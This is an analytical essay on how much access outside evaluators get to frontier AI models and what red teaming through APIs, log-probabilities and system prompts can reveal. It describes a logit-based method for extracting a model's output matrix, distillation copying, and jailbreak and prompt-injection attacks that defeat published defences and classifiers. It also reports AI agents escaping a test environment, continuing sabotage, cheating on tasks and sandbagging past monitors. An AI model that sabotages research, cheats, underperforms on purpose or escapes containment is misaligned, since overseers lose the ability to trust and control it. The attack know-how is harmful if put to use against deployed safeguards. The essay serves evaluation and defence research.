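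In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods and trying complex ones only when those fail. The team counts prompting as a simple method, but it also counts steering and probing, so following its advice can still require white-box access.

Time matters a great deal here. Suppose testers have $H$ hours and find $b$ flaws an hour by prompting. With internals they would find $w$ an hour, after $s$ hours of setup. Internals find more flaws if

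$$w(H-s) > bH$$

If setup takes 160 of 400 hours, work with internals has to find flaws about 1.7 times as fast as prompting to match it. With the same setup time and 2,000 hours in total, about 1.1 times is enough. The resources argument is therefore strongest for short tests, and a developer could weaken it by supplying tools that work on the first day. Counting flaws also treats them as equally important, but a team could find forty jailbreaks by prompting and miss a backdoor that mattered more than all of them.

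*AuditBench* (2026) gives the argument some support. An investigator agent used various tools to identify hidden behaviours in a set of models. It did best with black-box tools that organised its prompting, while white-box tools helped on only some of the models. Since the investigator was an AI agent, the experiment doesn't measure what a human team would find in a given number of hours. If agents become good at interpretability, specialist staff may stop being the main constraint.

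### What the view concedes

Tests through the deployed interface are best suited to assessing misuse by outsiders and much less suited to detecting a model's hidden aims. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its outputs may contain no evidence of the goal. Defenders of interface-only testing can answer that examining internals might not settle the matter either, though that doesn't make outputs sufficient. The discussion around *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* includes the point that it seems incredibly hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception.

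The threat-model argument also fails if someone steals the weights. Unlike a customer, a thief can run the model without its classifiers, fine-tune away its refusals and steer it. Mishra and colleagues accept this and treat steering as a real risk wherever an attacker can change activations directly.

Employees at the developer may use versions of the model with fewer filters and connect them to internal tools that no customer can reach. They can also start using the model before the public interface exists, so testing that interface would come too late to cover the first users.

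## The case for limiting access

Developers who restrict outside testers want to keep dangerous models and working attacks away from people who would misuse them, and to keep their designs away from competitors. Hurel and colleagues describe the result as a stalemate in which developers withhold access over security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. Different reasons apply to different permissions, though, so a developer could have a strong case for guarding its weights but a weak one for withholding log-probabilities.

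### Working out a design from the outputs

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that ordinary API access could reveal part of a closed model. Their attack, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), uses the last step of the computation. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ to get the logits:

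$$z = Wh$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers. Each prompt then yields 100,000 logits, all of which derive from just 4,096 numbers. An attacker who sends 5,000 different prompts can set the results side by side in a table $Z$ with 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns. If $H$ holds the 5,000 hidden vectors, which the attacker never sees, then

$$Z = WH$$

The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. For 5,000 unrelated columns it would be 5,000, but every column of $Z$ is a mixture of the 4,096 columns of $W$, so the rank of $Z$ can't exceed 4,096. The attacker can find the rank, and so the model's hidden size, with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition, which produces 4,096 sizeable values followed by values close to zero. Log-probabilities work nearly as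 well as logits, because they differ only by a constant in each column, which can raise the rank by one.

The calculation also yields $W$, up to an unknown invertible matrix $G$. The attacker can't tell the two apart because

$$WH = (WG)(G^{-1}H)$$

In this example, $W$ contains about 410 million numbers. If the whole model had 8 billion weights, the attacker would have about 5% of them in scrambled form and could not use them to answer questions.

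Carlini and colleagues explain their method using an API that returns every logit, which they call a "strawman". Real APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could also raise the scores of tokens they chose. This pushed unlikely tokens into the reported list, so the attackers could rebuild the full set of scores a few tokens at a time. For less than $20, they recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and learned that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole output matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

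Charnock and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that grey-box access can expose sensitive details of a model's architecture. It can, but knowing a model's hidden size is far from enough to copy the model. The attack is a reason to limit how many log-probabilities an anonymous customer can collect, but a much weaker reason to refuse log-probabilities to a known evaluator under contract.

### Copying a model by training on its answers

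A competitor can get much closer to a copy through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival who does the same to someone else's model can acquire its abilities in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money needed to develop them.

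Raw reasoning traces are especially valuable for distillation, in which a student model learns to predict each token of a teacher model's text. Training adjusts the student's weights where its predictions were poor. If the teacher solves a hard problem and returns only the result, the student has a few tokens to learn from and no example of how to reach it. The raw trace might add 2,000 tokens of intermediate steps, including failed attempts and corrections. A summary describes the general approach but leaves out most of those steps.

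*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, said the company would not show users the model's raw reasoning traces. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, which meant not training them on company policy, and it didn't want users to see text without that training. It also considered user experience and competitive advantage. An unpolished trace won't put off an evaluator under contract, so the commercial reason is the main one that applies to outside testing.

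In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models by generating over 16 million exchanges with them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, but some of its prompts were designed to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step.

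Anthropic later made larger accusations. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a threat report in which the company named seven laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic says Alibaba got Claude to expose its reasoning and turned the traces into fine-tuning data for its Qwen models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar charges in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They list extracting reasoning among the copiers' tactics and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained this way.

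The accusers have a stake in the competition with Chinese developers, and the exchange counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring. Even if every figure is right, the alleged copiers gained access as customers, mostly through false accounts and resellers, so denying access to evaluators would not have stopped them. An evaluator who sent 100,000 queries would collect less than a tenth of one per cent of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba. But an evaluator with raw traces would have better material, because the developer would be handing over what the copiers had to extract, and that is a good reason to control where the traces go.

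Defences against copying can also interfere with black-box testing. The US agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect a copier. Anthropic says the copiers stood out by sending very large numbers of repetitive prompts focused on particular capabilities. A red team measuring a capability through an ordinary account could easily do the same, and might then unknowingly test deliberately degraded answers. A developer that adopts this defence therefore has more reason to give evaluators an account it recognises.

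### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the approximation that distillation produces. The thief can run it without safeguards and gets the result of the developer's training without paying for it. The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the copy, fix faults in it or switch it off.

Meta's LLaMA is the clearest case of researcher access leading to a leak. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had no adequate means of controlling what happened to the weights after it sent them out. The leak is good evidence against giving evaluators copies to keep, but much weaker evidence against letting them run experiments on weights that stay on the developer's servers.

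Even then, someone might break in through the evaluator. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND catalogued dozens of ways to steal weights and recommended that developers keep fewer copies and authorise fewer people to reach them. A simple model shows why numbers matter. If each of $n$ accounts or machines has an independent chance $q$ of being the way in during a year, the chance of at least one breach is

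$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each point of entry independently has a 1% chance of being breached, twenty points give about an 18% chance of at least one breach, and a hundred give about 63%. But evaluators may add little to a developer's existing risk. If a hundred employees already have access, adding six evaluators with equally secure machines raises the chance from about 63% to 66%. The increase is larger if the evaluators' security is worse, which is plausible for a small non-profit targeted by a foreign intelligence service. Developers therefore have reason to care where evaluators work and whose computers they use.

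### Stolen credentials, leaked findings and misuse

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights may still want an evaluator's login, which could give access to a helpful-only model, or one with its classifiers off, that no customer can buy. Hurel and colleagues give an example from business software. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of those companies' data, then searched it for more passwords and keys. The companies were exposed through a supplier they trusted, and a developer can be exposed through an evaluator in the same way. Forgotten accounts add to the risk because an attacker can keep using access that should have ended with the test.

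A red team's findings are also a target for theft, because a good report on a model's safeguards is in effect a list of attacks that work until the developer fixes the faults. In early 2025 outside researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an attacker. Anyone who learned of that flaw before Microsoft repaired it could have read companies' internal files. Charnock and colleagues expect the danger to grow with access, since evaluators who can fine-tune a model or examine its classifiers learn more about how to defeat them. Yet a team with only an API account can also find a serious jailbreak. The risk therefore depends mostly on how testers store and disclose what they find, and limiting them to the API reduces it only to the extent that they find less.

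Evaluators could also misuse a model on purpose. Charnock and colleagues imagine, as an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack, but they give no real example. Hurel and colleagues illustrate misuse with a criminal who developed and sold ransomware using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but he doesn't appear to have been an evaluator.

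An accident may be the more likely danger. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). An outside team that runs a capable model with few safeguards on its own equipment would need containment at least as strong as OpenAI's, and a developer could reasonably ask for proof of it before allowing the test.

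### Know-how carried between rivals

Few organisations can test a frontier model, so the same evaluators tend to work for several developers. An evaluator who has spent a month inside one company will remember which approaches its engineers tried and which they abandoned. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could pass such knowledge to a competitor unintentionally. A contract can forbid them from sharing documents, but it's hard to stop them from drawing on what they remember, such as which approaches failed.

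According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), this worry shaped the talks about embedded evaluators. The developers discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would divide a small pool of experts and make it harder for any of them to compare companies.

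The facts of the best documented case so far remain disputed. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. It questioned them in September 2026 and then fired them. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face incident, denies being the source of a leak to the press.

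The case shows how closely OpenAI guards its model designs, though it doesn't establish that an evaluator leaked anything. Those designs also matter for safety. The three researchers had been worried about new architectures that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. If a developer adopted one, an evaluator would learn less from the reasoning trace, and might not realise it if they knew nothing about the architecture. Anthropic nevertheless told staff in its October agreement with METR not to share model architectures, because it considered them especially likely to leak.

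### Matching risks to permissions

Hurel and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to match types of access to the risks they create. They built a matrix of access types and risks through three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from frontier laboratories. Google supported the project, though the report includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. The report's summary describes six types of access and seven risks, with "weaponisation" (using a model to do real harm) as a possible outcome of the others. The printed matrix has eight types of access and a separate column for weaponisation.

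A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes only a little or indirectly. These are the ratings for queries, for reading a model's internals and for changing them:

| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading internals, including weights | Changing internals, including fine-tuning |
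|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model's capabilities from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | n/a |
| Tampering with the model | n/a | n/a | High |
| Jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
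| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | n/a | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most. They call their risk ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. They cite real incidents but didn't choose them to show what goes wrong in outside evaluations, and most come from other settings.

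The ratings do not rank types of access by danger. Queries are rated "high" for jailbreaks and reading the weights only "medium", because a jailbreak normally works through a query. Yet a person who copied the weights could remove the safeguards altogether. Every customer can also query the model, so a developer assessing the risk of admitting an evaluator should count only the risk that the evaluator adds, which is close to nothing for ordinary queries.

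The middle column has a different problem. It groups access to some activations with access to every weight. The "high" rating for theft comes from copying the weights, but an evaluator who trains a probe through an interface does not get a copy, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. The matrix therefore gives little guidance on this arrangement, which is the one advocates of white-box testing most often propose.

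The risk also depends heavily on which version of the model evaluators change. Fine-tuning for a test normally produces a separate model and leaves the version customers use unchanged. Hurel and colleagues describe tampering as a lasting alteration that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, which would be true if an evaluator could write to the customer version. The remaining danger is that someone takes or misuses the altered model, which is serious if its refusals have been removed but doesn't threaten the product itself.

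Google's support gives readers a reason to check whether the report by Hurel and colleagues exaggerates the risks, since a developer benefits from restrictions that sound like security. The recommendations don't suggest that it does. The first one on the report's overview page is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Charnock and colleagues likewise think that developers can probably manage the risks with technical, legal and physical safeguards, though they acknowledge that the staff who know how to set these up may not have time.

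### Trade secrets and embarrassment

Secrecy that protects a design can also protect a company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have more access, list reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" among the security risks of providing it. This harm differs from that of a leaked jailbreak, which criminals can use. An evaluator who reveals that a model deceives its users may hurt the company, but also tells the public something it needed to know.

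A developer that only wanted to protect trade secrets would ask to remove technical details from a report, but wouldn't need to control its conclusions or whether it was published. The developers' demands over publication are therefore some of the best available evidence about their motives.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

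Both companies dispute this, at least partly. OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. Anthropic says the description doesn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate. That goes beyond protecting trade secrets. It might prevent an inexperienced team from publishing a mistake, but it would also let Anthropic hold back an accurate finding that made it look bad.

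The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, shows how hard it can be to tell apart the motives for limiting access, even afterwards. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. METR and Redwood stand by their findings, praise the access they eventually got, and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

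They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company that can choose its evaluators may not need to censor them. Under terms Anthropic later agreed with METR, METR can publicly question a redaction. This helps readers see what the company has removed, but not what an evaluator decided to leave out in the hope of being asked back.

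## What API access and system-prompt control can find

Red teamers have broken some of the best-defended systems with little more than an ordinary API account, but they have had far more trouble using that access to show that a system is safe.

### Jailbreaks in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023. In its safeguard tests, red teamers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests to the same model. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

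UK AISI timed an expert finding universal jailbreaks for biological misuse requests on two leading models released six months apart. The first took ten minutes and the second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. But the expert used a publicly known vulnerability on the first model and had to invent a new attack for the second, so the gap mostly reflects the first developer's failure to fix a known problem. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. It also warns that a model that complies may still give answers that are wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

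Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak took about five hours of work for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were barely more resistant to attack, and the institute attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. Anyone claiming that a model withstood hours of expert attack therefore needs to state which topic the experts were asking about.

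Later tests had the same main result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

These testers had much more access than a customer. They could read the safety monitoring model's reasoning and its exact policy wording, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. In a separate biosecurity project, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and helpful-only models. The institute's results therefore show what well-informed attackers can do, and an outsider with only an account might need longer.

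OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. If the tests consist mainly of attacks OpenAI already knew about, the 91.5% figure could overstate Astra's robustness.

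### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* shows how misleading tests with a fixed set of attacks can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had tested their defences with lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks that used little computing power, and had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

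Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's interests.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
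| RPO | Adds a specially optimised prompt | 96% and 98%, with two different attacks |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% for all three |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

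The rows are not directly comparable because the team used different benchmarks for different defences. The contrast with the older tests is clearer, since MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of attacks on the fixed version of the same benchmark.

Some of these tests used more than black-box access. The attack on the detectors could see their confidence scores, and one attack on RPO used gradients. But the gradients didn't help much. That attack succeeded 96% of the time, while one that learned from a score for each attempt reached 98%. The researchers call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend working directly on the text. With MELON, knowing the published paper and code raised the success rate from 76% to 95%, but that is information about the defence rather than deeper access to the model.

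The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human red teamers. On a selection of the defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans succeeded 100% of the time despite having only limited information and feedback. A scenario counted as broken if any of the humans broke it, so a developer that hires two contractors for a week shouldn't expect the same coverage.

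### An attack that learns only whether it was blocked

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a fully automated attack that needs much less feedback. Its only feedback from each attempt is whether a classifier blocked the input. The institute used it against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 and against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Only one attack had fully succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers in over 3,700 hours of human red teaming.

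The institute then asked difficult questions about biological misuse that it hadn't used to develop the attack, and scored the answers for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries, and raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%. Basic prompting techniques to draw out better answers raised it to 68%. Against OpenAI's classifier, the attack took about $210 and 800,000 queries, and the average score was 75.6%.

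Those prices exclude most of the work. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack gets past only the classifier, so to overcome the model's own refusals, UK AISI added a basic jailbreak that a person had found. The institute says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop.

More importantly, the institute's accounts were exempt from enforcement such as bans. The testers could see no more than a customer sees, but they could keep testing after so many blocked requests that the developer would probably have closed an ordinary account. A developer can grant this exemption without revealing anything about the model, and black-box tests of a strong classifier may find little without it.

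UK AISI concludes that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures. Anthropic has described a newer classifier system, whose first stage reads the model's activations, and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

### Testing the model as an operator could set it up

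A tester who has the cleaning-products shop's real system prompt can examine the assistant that customers will use. The tester can also write new system prompts to find out what happens when an operator is careless or malicious.

Testers may not control all of the model's instructions. For actions on a computer, OpenAI puts its own policy on asking users for confirmation in a system message, and operators can add theirs in a separate "developer message". A tester with an ordinary account could tell the model to ask before buying anything and see whether it does, but the result would reflect OpenAI's rules as well as the operator's.

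Controlling the system prompt also helps testers separate the operator's rules from the model's trained behaviour. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who know the prompt may be able to tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it couldn't or because the prompt forbade it. Suppose a tester asks the shop's assistant 200 questions about toxic fumes and it refuses 180. When the tester removes the shop's prompt and asks again, it refuses 60. The shop's rules account for the other 120 refusals, and those rules don't protect people who use the same model through a different operator.

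Such rules may not protect the shop's own customers very well either. *The Attacker Moves Second* found no measurable difference in the types of attack that worked on the same models with and without prompt-based defences.

Testers can use the same control to build scenarios for agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools. The software and instructions around the model, called the scaffold, strongly affect how well an agent performs. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, including its system prompt and tools, without changing the model itself, and success on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the agent also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% as much text.

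Scenarios can reveal a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. OpenAI describes a test in which UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the role of an AI research agent to see whether it would sabotage safety research. The institute found no confirmed sabotage when the model started from scratch. When the model was placed partway through work where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. The institute had the model's full reasoning traces as well as its outputs. It advises caution because the scenarios were limited and the model sometimes showed awareness that it was being evaluated.

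Agents also do things the tester didn't plan for. In the institute's cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples. On one impossible task it ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. A tester who only asked the model questions would have had little chance of seeing that.

### What 10,000 clean trials can rule out

Suppose testers send a model $n$ requests and it handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

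$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were any higher than this, testers would get a completely clean result less than 5% of the time.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion similar requests. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

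Real failure rates can easily be low enough for a test of this size to miss them. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the last reply in each. From these replies, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a tester who drew 10,000 turns at random would have about a 42% chance of seeing no violations.

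The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of requests as future use. Adversarial testing breaks both assumptions. Red teamers often reword the same idea many times. If 10,000 prompts are 200 versions each of 50 ideas, and the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have run closer to 50 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 6%, not 0.03%.

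Attackers also learn from their failures and reuse their successes. Anthropic's classifiers held the average score on UK AISI's questions at 0% until the institute finished developing its attack, which then worked on questions the institute had never tried before. Clean trials with ordinary prompts, however many there were, could not have limited the possible failure rate for prompts that carried the attack. The bound therefore helps estimate how often a model will harm people who use it normally, but it is of very little use for estimating how often someone trying to break the model will succeed.

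For determined attackers, the effort needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure, which the institute reports in expert hours. But the time an expert takes is only an upper limit on the difficulty. If an expert finds a jailbreak in seven hours, a luckier or more skilled attacker might find another in one. If a team finds nothing in 100 hours, that result depends on how good the team was.

### What the outputs leave undecided

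Outsiders often can't tell whether a model refused a request or a filter blocked it, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can matter. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, close to its 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% at first and on none after OpenAI made further fixes.

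An outsider would have seen only the last two numbers, which are good news about the product but don't show that the model itself had almost no resistance to this attack and that nearly all the protection came from the filters. A tester can discover this only if the developer allows the filters to be turned off. In the biosecurity tests, OpenAI disabled selected safeguards so that UK AISI could probe the parts of the system separately.

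Weak performance is just as hard to interpret. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may be refusing in a way that looks like failure. The tester may also have prompted it badly, as the 10-point gain from UK AISI's better scaffold suggests. A helpful-only version removes most of the trained refusals, but its failures could still reflect missing skill or poor prompting. The model may also be sandbagging. UK AISI found that monitors without access to internals sometimes couldn't distinguish sandbagging from honest mistakes, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to evade its monitors.

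Failures thus tend to understate ability, but successes can also mislead. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. According to OpenAI, METR detected so much cheating that it didn't consider the result robust. The outputs showed that the model had met the scoring rules, but METR still had to decide whether it had done the task.

Finally, testers may not know whether customers will get the version they tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation before release. Successful red teaming makes this more likely because the developer fixes what testers find. Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response until the launch on 9 July. A jailbreak rate from the first week would not describe the launched product, and fixing the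 reported attacks doesn't show how well the new version would resist new ones.

Buying an ordinary account after release avoids some of this uncertainty, but different accounts may get different treatment. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can also move suspicious accounts to stricter blocking, and verified security researchers can apply for looser limits. A red teamer who spends a week sending attack prompts could easily be flagged, and would then be testing a more cautious system than a new attacker would face on the first day.

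## What log-probabilities and classifier scores add

A tester who sees only answers can't tell a prompt that nearly worked from one that had no chance, because both end in a refusal. Log-probabilities and classifier scores show the difference, so testers can learn from failed attempts.

### The probability of one answer

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

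$$\ln P(y\mid x)=\sum_t \ln P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a red team wants to know how likely the shop's assistant is to write a particular ten-token sentence of dangerous advice. If each token has a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Each token's natural log-probability is about −2.3, and the ten add up to about −23.

If a model has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of answering a prompt with a particular ten-token sentence, testers who can only sample answers would need about 30 billion of them for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. Testers with log-probabilities can calculate the sentence's probability by running the model once over the prompt and sentence together and adding up the log-probabilities of the sentence's ten tokens.

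This only works if the interface scores text that the tester supplies. Some interfaces score only the tokens the model generated, plus a short list of the most likely alternatives at each position. The tokens in this example would always appear in a list of twenty, because at most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more. A tester could therefore collect the ten numbers one at a time if the interface lets users write the start of the model's answer. A token with a probability of one in a million would probably be missing from the list.

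Reasoning models add another difficulty because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. One pass gives the probability after a single reasoning trace, so the tester has to average over many traces to estimate the overall probability.

### Many wordings of the same advice

The assistant could give the same dangerous advice in a different order or in another language. If a million different answers would do the same harm, and each had a probability of one in 10 billion, the probability of getting one of them would be one in 10,000. The probability of a single harmful answer is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, which may be far higher. A high probability for one answer is alarming, but finding a low one is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

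Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, faced this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how likely a query was to get instructions for making a dangerous substance. They mainly used the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, and also used the probability of a revealing keyword within that sentence, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. The keyword's probability is higher, but an attacker can exploit it only by writing the start of the model's answer.

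A smaller experiment sampled many answers and counted those that contained the keyword. This method catches other wordings, but it takes much more compute and is still only an approximation, because it would also count a warning never to mix bleach with anything.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast what a model would do after release, when it would receive far more queries than any test set contains. Much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to produce harm, so their method looks only at the top of the range. They convert each query's probability of producing the behaviour, $p$, into a score:

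$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that the score exceeded by one query in $n$ should rise roughly linearly with $\ln n$. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing harm, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 at one in 10,000 and about 3.4 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing harm each time someone sent it. Testers who took one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

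To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

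The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

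In the smaller experiment with sampled answers, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But the researchers took just 100 to 500 answers per query, so this result is weak evidence about much rarer behaviour.

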